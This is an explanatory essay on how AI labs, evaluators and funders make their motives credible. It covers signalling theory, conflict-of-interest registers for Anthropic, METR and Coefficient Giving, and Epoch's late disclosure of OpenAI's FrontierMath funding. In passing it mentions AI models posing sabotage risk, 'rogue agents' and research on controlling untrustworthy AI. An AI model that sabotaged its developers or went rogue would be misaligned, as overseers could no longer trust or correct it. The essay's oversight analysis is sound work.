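# How AI safety organizations make their stated motives credible to outsiders

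## Why good motives are hard to prove

Many organizations that shape artificial intelligence (AI) say they work for the public good. Some are companies that build AI systems, and others are nonprofits that test those systems, campaign for laws or give out money. All of them need outsiders, such as legislators, journalists, customers, donors and job applicants, to believe them. But outsiders cannot observe an organization's motives directly and can only guess at them from what it says and does. Economists, political scientists and management scholars have studied this kind of guessing since at least the 1950s, and their results apply to AI with some adjustment.

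The organizations differ in what they want people to believe. A *safety-branded lab* is a company that builds advanced AI and gives safety as a main reason for existing or for being trusted. Its leaders want outsiders to believe that the world is safer with the company at the front of the field than without it, and that the company will hold back even when doing so costs money. *Evaluators* are outside bodies that test AI models or check a developer's claims about risk. They need people to believe that they would reach the same verdict even if the developer objected. Advocacy groups want legislators to believe that the laws the groups favor would protect the public and not merely suit their donors or allies. Funders, mostly foundations and rich individuals, want people to believe that their grants go to the best work rather than to friends or to projects that raise the value of their own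 investments.

Any AI safety organization can have a *conflict of interest*, a tie that could bias its judgement, whether or not it has done so. An evaluator who owns shares in a lab may judge that lab fairly, but the conflict still exists because an outsider cannot tell whether the judgement is biased. Anthropic, the prominent safety-branded lab that makes the Claude models, is an example of an organization with both safety goals and commercial interests. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate committee that the company works to build reliable and steerable AI systems, and in the next sentence that it had become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world. Both statements can be true, but a senator might still wonder whether the company would put safety first if it conflicted with profit.

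### Sincerity, pressure and competence

Critics of these organizations often treat three questions as one: whether an organization is sincere, whether it will stay sincere under pressure, and whether it is competent. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reported an accusation of insincerity, that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were hype meant to help it corner the market. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* dealt with a complaint about the second question. Anthropic had loosened its frontier safety policy (a developer's published rules for testing dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them), and it no longer promised to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. Many outsiders concluded that the company would make some effort, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.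 They could believe this without thinking that anybody had lied. Competence is a separate question because a lab whose leaders are sincere, and stay so under pressure, can still run a test that misses the danger.

The standard model of trust in management research makes roughly the same division. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party", and trace it to three perceived qualities. *Ability* is skill in the relevant domain, which corresponds to competence. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive, which is close to sincerity. *Integrity*, the quality most relevant to pressure, is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge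 it by past consistency and by whether words match deeds. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity in this sense unless the other party accepts that principle.

Mayer and his colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people know much about each other's benevolence. They built the model for two people at work, so it may not apply to a company and the public. If it does, most outsiders never get past the early stage, because they never deal with an AI lab closely enough to learn whether its leaders care about them. The lab's record of kept and broken promises should then count for more than its expressions of goodwill.

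Trust is not good in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes being trusted, which is a fact about the audience, from being trustworthy, which is a fact about the organization. Good publicity can win trust for an untrustworthy lab, while a careful but secretive evaluator may deserve trust and not get it. O'Neill's goal is well-placed trust, meaning that people trust those who are trustworthy and no one else. An organization that shares this goal has to supply evidence that could have counted against it.

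### Why statements carry so little

*Cheap talk* is a statement, such as "We put safety first", that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still convey some information, and works out how much. In its model, a better-informed sender makes a report, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. The sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver can expect to do better when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

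A small example with invented numbers shows why good motives are hard to prove. A lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the lab wants them looser by 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rules and the ones it wants. If the regulator took the lab's figures at face value, the lab would understate every figure by 0.1, so the regulator can't trust exact figures. The lab can credibly send only a coarse message, "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the regulator responds by setting strictness at the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a true danger of exactly 0.7, the lab wants a strictness of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so they suit it equally well. At any other level of danger,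 the truthful message gets the lab the response it prefers. If the gap in preferences widens to 0.25, the regulator can't trust even the coarse message.

The reassuring message covers 70% of the scale and the alarming one only 30%, so an admission against interest is more precise than reassurance from a party that wants to reassure. But it is hard to know what a party's interest is. The expert in the Washington Examiner thought that alarming statements served Anthropic commercially. If so, they deserve the skepticism that reassurance usually gets.

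According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but it conveys nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum, with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, at the other. A lab's statements about its own motives are close to cheap talk, while its audited accounts are close to verifiable disclosure.

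### Acts that cost the insincere more

A *costly signal* is an act that would cost an insincere organization more than a sincere one. The idea comes from the economics of hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can see applicants' education but not their ability. Less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs less able workers *y* but costs more able workers only *y*/2, because the more able find study easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

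If *y\** is 1.5, a less able worker who studies gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the wage of 1 without studying. A more able worker who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. So only the more able workers study, and the employer's belief about education turns out correct even if the education taught them nothing. The same holds for any *y\** between 1 and 2. Below 1 everyone studies, and above 2 nobody does, so education doesn't separate the two groups in either case.

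An action does little to distinguish sincere AI labs from insincere ones if both would take it or both would refuse. Any company can publish a statement of safety principles, whatever its motives. Closing down altogether may well be something both kinds of lab would refuse to do, since a sincere lab may believe its presence makes the field safer. An observer therefore learns little about a lab's motives from its refusal to close.

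A signal can also lose its value when it becomes easy to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million cover letters on the job platform Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the platform gave some workers a tool that wrote letters tailored to each job post. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Safety documents may also lose their value as a signal as more companies learn to produce them. If readers then rely on track records, established organizations will have an advantage over new ones with equally good intentions.

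Spence's applicants pay to reveal qualities they already have. The economist Thomas Schelling described how a party can instead change its own incentives so that its promise becomes true. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him if he only says so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to believe him.

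Schelling also saw how such commitments could fail. The seller might find the third party and pay for the buyer's release, although bets with many people would make that harder. Staking a reputation works only if others know what was promised and what then happened, so an AI company that promises to act on the results of secret tests has staked very little. Cooperating with testers is not a commitment by itself either, since it can give officials information without removing any of the company's options. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress about the company's voluntary agreement to let a US government agency test its models before release, and added that Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems".

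### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this line of thought to AI. It used a typology from political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterward.

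| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
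| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset the cost over time | Investments in more interpretable models |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well, but it doesn't fit a testing facility, which costs the same whether or not the company ever heeds the results. For sunk and installment costs, a better test is Spence's, which is whether an insincere organization would have been less willing to incur them.

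An organization with bad motives is sometimes more willing to spend money on appearing trustworthy than one with good motives. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that sunk costs are a poor way to do this, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm. It will therefore spend as much as the restrained state does and wait. The argument is about states, and a company is subject to courts, customers and its own staff in a way that a dominant state might not be, but it partly applies to AI labs. If a lab that plans to cut corners later would gain a great deal from being trusted, then spending on looking safe is weaker evidence of good motives than the amount suggests.

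Patell and Guest describe two further problems that can arise later even if an organization is sincere today. In a *power shift*, the sender becomes so strong that penalties that once mattered no longer do; a fine that would hurt a young company might be trivial to it ten years later. In a *type shift*, the sender's aims change, because new people take over or the existing ones come to want different things. Signals about present character do not help with either problem. Reducible costs do somewhat better, since they give the sender a material reason to behave later. For example, a lab could place money in escrow and get it back only if it kept its promise, though the sum would have to outweigh the gain from breaking it. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were also the only kind that made a threat more believable when the cost was low.

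Outsiders can also misjudge how much a company gives up when it signals its motives. A contract that looks lucrative from outside may have been one the company was glad to lose. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that not every signal is intentional.

### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on all this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. To update a belief, one writes it as odds and multiplies:

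odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. An observer starts out 50% confident that a lab is sincere. The lab then publishes a page about its commitment to safety. Suppose 95% of sincere labs publish such a page, and 90% of insincere ones do. A sincere lab is then only about 1.06 times as likely to publish one (0.95/0.90), so the observer's confidence rises to about 51%. Now suppose the lab instead refuses a lucrative contract on safety grounds, as 60% of sincere labs and 15% of insincere ones would. A sincere lab is 4 times as likely to refuse, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the observer's confidence rises to 80%. An observer who started at 20% would reach only 50% on the same evidence.

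A missing safety page can be stronger evidence about a lab's motives than a published one. If 5% of sincere labs and 10% of insincere labs publish no safety page, an outsider who starts out 50% confident that a lab is sincere should drop to 33% on finding no page, but rise only to about 51% on finding one. The credibility lost by omitting a page may be why nearly all labs publish one.

Much of the disagreement between admirers and critics of a lab is about how likely an insincere lab would be to act the same way. They can agree on every fact about a refused contract and still reach very different conclusions about the lab's motives. An admirer thinks that few insincere labs would turn the contract down. A critic who sees refusals as good advertising might put the figure at 50% instead of 15%, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.2 and raises belief in the lab's sincerity to only 55%.

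Ratios for separate acts can be multiplied only if the acts are independent once one knows whether the lab is sincere. Suppose the lab refuses the contract, delays a product and publicly calls for stricter laws, and each act alone has a ratio of 4. If the acts are independent in this sense, the combined ratio is 64, which takes belief from 50% to above 98%. But suppose all three follow from one decision by the lab's leaders to build a reputation for restraint before a sale of shares, so that a lab that does one does them all. Then 60% of sincere labs and 15% of insincere ones do all three. The combined ratio is still 4, and belief rises only to 80%, the same as after one act.

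Most real cases lie in between. How much each new act should change belief depends on how likely it was, *given the acts already known*, for a sincere lab compared with an insincere one. If 95% of sincere labs that refuse such a contract go on to call for stricter laws, and 90% of insincere ones do too, the call multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.06 and raises belief from 80% to 81%. Common causes are easy to overlook when the evidence comes from different organizations. Praise for a lab from an evaluator, an advocacy group and a policy institute may be not much stronger evidence than praise from one of them if the same donor funds all three.

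### Whether motives matter at all

Someone might object that the effort to prove motives is misplaced, because if laws, contracts and inspections bind what an organization does, it makes no difference what its leaders want. In the model of trust that Mayer and his colleagues built, people can cooperate with a party they do not trust when outside controls will punish deceit, because the controls remove most of the risk. On this view, a legislator should work on writing better rules instead of asking whether a lab is sincere.

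Better rules would reduce the need for trust, and an enforceable rule is usually worth more than an assurance, but no set of rules covers every decision. Rules can address only the dangers their writers have thought of, and AI developers keep meeting new ones. A test result may fall just under the threshold, a model may show an ability that no rule mentions, or an engineer may notice something odd a week before a launch and have to decide whether to raise it. Rules also can't be fully enforced. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist, and a regulator overseeing a secretive company faces a similar problem. In all these cases, outsiders depend on the motives and judgment of someone inside the organization.

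## Listing the money, equity and personal ties

Outsiders often depend on the judgment of people inside an organization, so they need to know what could bias it. A register of conflicts lists the organization's ties, with enough detail to show how much each one matters. The organization can compile the register itself, or a journalist or legislator can compile one from public documents.

### What to record about each tie

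A useful entry says who has the tie, how large it is, which way it could bias them, which decision it could affect, and whether the organization can remove it, reduce it or only disclose it. "Some of our staff have links to AI companies" is too vague to provide any of this. A better entry would be "The lead author of our report on Lab X is married to a Lab X engineer who owns $2 million of its shares," which covers nearly all of it and makes it obvious that the organization should choose another lead author.

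The register should list the size of each financial tie next to figures that readers can compare it with. In an invented example, a donor gives an evaluator $1 million a year and also owns $500 million of shares in a lab that the evaluator tests. If a damning report took 1% off the lab's value, the donor would lose $5 million, five times the yearly grant, so the register should show the shares next to the grant. It should also show the evaluator's budget, because losing this donor would be much harder for an evaluator that spends $2 million a year than for one that spends $40 million.

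The direction in which a tie might bias an evaluator is harder to judge, and people often assume they know it. A friend at a lab gives an evaluator a reason to go easy on that lab, while a grant from someone who fears AI gives them a reason to find danger. Having both ties doesn't make an evaluator neutral, since the friendship may affect one report and the grant another.

Grants, shares, salaries and free use of AI models are fairly easy to list. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a good starting point for personal ties. It requires the funder's grant investigators to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others. An organization's list should also include any shared office, who pays the rent, and how often people from the two organizations meet. For someone who has changed jobs, it should give the date of the move and anything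 the person still owns from the old job. Future jobs also matter because evaluators and labs hire from the same small pool, and a researcher who may want a job at a lab next year has a reason not to anger it.

Every figure should come from a legal filing or the organization's own pages, because commentary on this subject contains errors. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) traces many real ties, but it says Coefficient Giving has donated about $336 million to all causes since 2011. Earlier, the essay gives the same figure for the funder's spending on AI safety alone since 2017. The total for all causes is about $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The essay also says a $37.8 billion pledge by Anthropic's founders is "roughly seven times" the $336 million, when it is more than 110 times as much.

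### From Good Ventures to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the dominant private funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so the couple work closely with Coefficient. Coefficient began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). News reports date its founding to either 2011 or 2017, apparently because they count different events.

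Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares. The foundation gains when Anthropic does well, but its adviser, Coefficient, funds groups that study and criticize Anthropic. This creates an incentive to favor grants that don't reduce the company's value. The register should keep the size of the holding as "unknown" until Good Ventures or a filing discloses it, because any estimate from an old funding round would now be far off. The foundation could remove the tie by selling the shares, or reduce it by handing them to a manager who has no contact with grantmakers.

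Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which discloses that Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient. A refusal on its own is weak evidence of bias, because a funder with no AI shares might also doubt that campaigning for a pause works. A better test would be to compare Coefficient's grants with those of funders that have similar views about AI risk but no stake in a lab.

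Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined the company in January 2025 to work on its frontier safety policy. He led the revision of that policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Karnofsky has said publicly that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI.

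The register should record two separate conflicts. At Anthropic, Karnofsky works on the rules for when the company should hold back, but his household gains if it does not. That tie is large, and he could remove it only by leaving the work to someone else. At Coefficient, the possible influence is weaker and harder to see, because it depends on former colleagues who may like him, owe him their jobs or share his views. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's new job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but argued that no mechanism existed to prevent it. The second claim goes too far, because Coefficient can reassign a grant if its investigator has a close friend at stake, although this depends on the investigator reporting the friendship.

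Other people have made similar moves. Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, now works for the evaluator METR. Smith reports that Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead work on disease at the OpenAI Foundation. Such moves are common in small fields, and the new employer often benefits from hiring someone who knows the subject. They also mean that the person judging an organization may have helped to build it.

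A second chain starts with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to AI safety groups. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, as a biased grader would, but an unbiased one might too. It has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which a grader protecting its funder's investment would have been less likely to do.

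Tallinn's shares gain from Anthropic's growth, but he has also signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. His grants would look like an investor's attempt to buy approval if a register listed only his shares, and disinterested if it listed only his views.

### The founders' pledge and the money to come

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic called these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

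The pledge's reported value roughly tripled between March and November 2026, although the promise itself did not change. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, using an outside estimate of the founders' holdings and a company valuation of $380 billion. By October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used a count of roughly 1.69 billion founders' shares and the latest private price to reach $79.4 billion. At the listing price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The register should therefore record the number of pledged shares, about 1.35 billion, and calculate the dollar value from the current price.

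Keeping the pledge in full would greatly reduce the founders' personal stake, but they would still hold about 340 million shares. At $83 each, those are worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion per founder. A 1% fall in the price would cost each of them about $40 million.

It also leaves the founders' control of the company largely intact. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in how that company votes by holding on to just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. The register should therefore list money and control as separate ties, since a founder can give away the money and still keep control.

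Two other pools of charitable money depend on Anthropic's share price. The company put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into its wholly owned Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. A charity that hopes for money from the fund therefore has two reasons to want a higher share price, because the fund's shares would be worth more and the fund might receive more of them. Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, by one estimate that Canelakes cites, and Anthropic's matching contributions could add $53 billion.

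Little of this money is available yet. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. But a nonprofit that hopes to apply for some of this money in 2027 already has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

Another problem is that the budget for checking AI companies may come to rise and fall with their share prices, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation would together have about $370 billion to give. If they gave a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion. If AI shares then halved in value, the giving would halve too, perhaps just when struggling companies were most tempted to cut corners.

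This is a forecast about future funding, and Coefficient's present budget still comes mostly from the Facebook fortune. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Donors can also sell their AI shares and invest the money elsewhere, so that the price of AI shares no longer affects what they can give. The dependence is greatest between the pledge and the sale, so a recipient should ask its donors when they plan to sell.

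Dependence on one funder can be a problem even when no AI shares are involved. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Coefficient then awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025. These figures exaggerate the instability, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year they win it. Still, an organization whose income depends on one funder's decision has a strong reason to keep that funder happy.

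### Whether safety staff should hold equity

Many people who do safety work at AI labs own shares in them. Critics argue that anyone who evaluates a lab's models should not risk losing a lot of money if the evaluation goes badly. Defenders reply that the money can do a lot of good and that owning shares has little effect on their decisions.

Suppose a safety evaluator owns $10 million of her employer's shares, and a finding that delays a launch would lower the share price by 5%. Reporting it would cost her $500,000, or $250,000 if she had pledged half her shares to charity. But Anthropic matches such pledges, at a rate of three to one for longer-serving staff. With that match, her $5 million pledge would bring charities $20 million, and the finding would cost them $1 million. The pledge would therefore halve her personal financial incentive to approve the model but add a larger charitable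 one.

Some employees who hold equity say they have never noticed it affecting them, even when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. This is poor evidence, because people are often unaware of what influences them. They are more convincing when they argue that colleagues, friends and the wish to keep a good job distort their thinking far more than shares do. That may be true, but it is hard to see why someone under heavy social pressure to approve a model should take on financial pressure as well. Another defense is that an employee's own shares barely change her incentives, because colleagues with similar values hold vastly more and plan to give to the same causes. This applies only to the money she plans to donate, because she would still lose money she meant to keep if the shares fell.

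Defenders also point out that a warning is more persuasive from someone who loses money by giving it. This can work inside a company, where colleagues know what everyone has at stake. Outsiders, however, may dismiss the warning as hype, so they will find a safety evaluator who owns no shares easier to believe.

A lab could pay cash instead of shares, either to all its staff or only to those who judge whether its models are safe. If it expected safety staff to turn down shares without replacing them, they would take a large pay cut, and some would move to capability work (research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful). Cash of equal value avoids this. The case for cash is strongest for the few people who can delay or approve a launch, because their conflict of interest is sharpest and the cost to the company is small. Anthropic's stock market listing also changes what an entry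 in the register means, because keeping shares will become a choice for many employees once they are free to sell in spring 2027. Until recently, most had few chances to do so.

### The register for METR

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems and reviews what their developers say about risk. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. The register below lists ties that could affect such a review.

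| Tie | Who holds it, and how large it is | Which way it pulls | Decision it touches | What METR can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies and frontier lab employees | METR accepts none | No pull | None | Already removed |
| Free tokens (units of AI use that labs normally charge for) | METR; "significant", with no dollar value given | Toward good relations with the labs | What to test, and how bluntly to report it | Reduce, by publishing the value and paying for some |
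| Grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends | METR; amount not stated | Both ways, because Tallinn holds Anthropic shares and fears AI | Reports on Anthropic | Reduce with a cap, or remove |
| Grants from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's | METR; the original donors may be unknown | Depends on the donors | Reports on any lab | Reduce, by asking funds to leave out lab employees' money |
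| Friendships and other social ties with lab staff | Individual staff; METR acknowledges that such ties exist | Mostly toward leniency | Who reviews which lab | Reduce through recusal, and disclose the rest |
| Past and future jobs | Individual staff | Toward old colleagues and possible employers | Hiring, and who reviews which lab | Reduce with waiting periods |
| Donors and staff who already think AI is dangerous | The whole organization | Toward alarming findings | Which risks to study | Disclose |

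METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter, so each entry needs a date. It used to accept money from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was generally stricter in practice. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

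This rule blocks the most obvious way for Anthropic's new wealth to reach METR. Karnofsky has written that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. Their money may still reach METR indirectly through pooled funds. If a lab employee gives to a fund whose managers then choose METR, it isn't clear that the employee directed the money there. METR also thanks donors from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of the Anthropic shares sold by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024. Those donors may have no personal stake in Anthropic, but a careful register would record whether they do.

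The Good Ventures chain appears to matter less for METR than critics of the field might assume. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, but the list is incomplete, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces a grant of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to METR's predecessor in 2022. The same essay presents METR as having moved away from the usual funders. This is only partly right, because the list includes Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

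In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR's social ties and indirect grants keep it from being independent. This could be true without anyone being dishonest. Transformer makes a related point about the whole field, that many of the people who monitor Anthropic share a worldview with many who work there. Reviewers who learned to think about AI risk alongside a lab's staff may find the same arguments convincing and miss the same problems. Recusal does little to fix this, because the colleague who takes over probably shares the same assumptions.

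Ties to a lab reduce the value of an evaluator's approval without destroying it, and evaluators with no ties have weaknesses of their own. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe. If an evaluator with no ties approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the observer's belief to 82%. If an evaluator with friends at the lab approves 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, its approval raises that belief to only 66%. But an outsider who knows less about AI might approve 90% of safe models and, by mistake, 40% of unsafe ones. Approval from that outsider would raise the belief to 69%, hardly more than approval from the evaluator with friends at the lab. Lack of expertise is a real problem, and Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

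In the example, the evaluator's ties make its criticism slightly more informative. The evaluator with friends at the lab is 10 times as likely to reject an unsafe model as a safe one (50% compared with 5%), while the evaluator with no ties is 8 times as likely. A legislator could reasonably give full weight to a warning from METR about Anthropic and look for a second opinion when METR is reassuring. Gyges's conclusion would be right if METR approved unsafe models almost as often as safe ones, but the ties alone don't show that it does.

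### What medicine found about sponsorship

In medicine, studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer tend to favor the product more often than studies with other funding. The standard source is *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical research. The review covered 75 papers that compared the two groups of studies for drugs or devices. Favorable results on whether the product worked were 1.27 times as common in the sponsored studies, and favorable conclusions were 1.34 times as common. If half of the other studies had favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

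The sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the usual checks of quality. They were about as good at assigning patients to treatments at random, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias. A sponsor can, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative and then run the rest of the study faultlessly.

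These figures do not transfer directly to METR, because the sponsors in the review were the manufacturers, and METR takes no money from the labs. They apply more closely to a lab's test of its own model, or to a test by an evaluator the lab pays. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair payment for their work, so the comparison matters for how the field develops. The review didn't measure the effect of friendships, free products or donors who own shares in the manufacturer. The studies also weren't randomly assigned to sponsors, and companies may choose to test the drugs they most expect to work, so some of the gap may not be bias.

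The effect could be larger in AI, because drug trials usually have to state in advance what they will measure, while an AI evaluator has more freedom to choose its tests and decide when a result is worrying. It could also be smaller, because METR's ties are less direct than a manufacturer's payment. The finding that careful methods do not rule out bias in the choice of question does seem to carry over. Someone who reads a rigorous report on an AI model still has reason to check the register, and then to ask which tests the evaluator decided not to run.

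## Disclosing conflicts and letting staff speak

A register of ties helps outsiders only if they see the relevant entry when judging a claim. A useful disclosure therefore repeats the entry's details alongside the claim and says what the organization did about the tie. An evaluator might write: "The engineer who built the software for these tests left Lab X in March 2025 and still owns about $400,000 of its shares. Two colleagues with no ties to Lab X chose the tests and wrote the conclusions without her." A skeptical reader can then make a specific objection, such as that someone else should have checked the software.

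Contributors also need the disclosure before they agree to help, and readers need it before they rely on the result. It should appear beside the finding and in any post that announces the finding, because far more people will see a headline score than will open the paper.

### FrontierMath and its late disclosure

FrontierMath is a benchmark that tests AI models on very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, created it with help from outside mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly who had paid.

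Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but the announcement did not mention OpenAI. Epoch received it shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December and reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner, but still did not say that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

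*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, made the complaint public in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch should have insisted on openness with contributors when it negotiated the contract. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and he pointed to a *holdout set*, problems withheld from OpenAI so that Epoch could check OpenAI's results. Epoch was still finishing that set. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test, The Decoder reported.

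The late disclosure did damage because people made decisions without facts that might have changed them, even though nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. A mathematician who objected to helping OpenAI had little use for learning about the funding after writing the questions. Epoch says the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, so that failure was easier to avoid than the delay in telling the public. The contract required that delay, and an evaluator can refuse such a term only before it signs.

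Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without waiting for complaints. It also settled on a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI could still hire mathematicians to solve them, so the holdout set makes cheating more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

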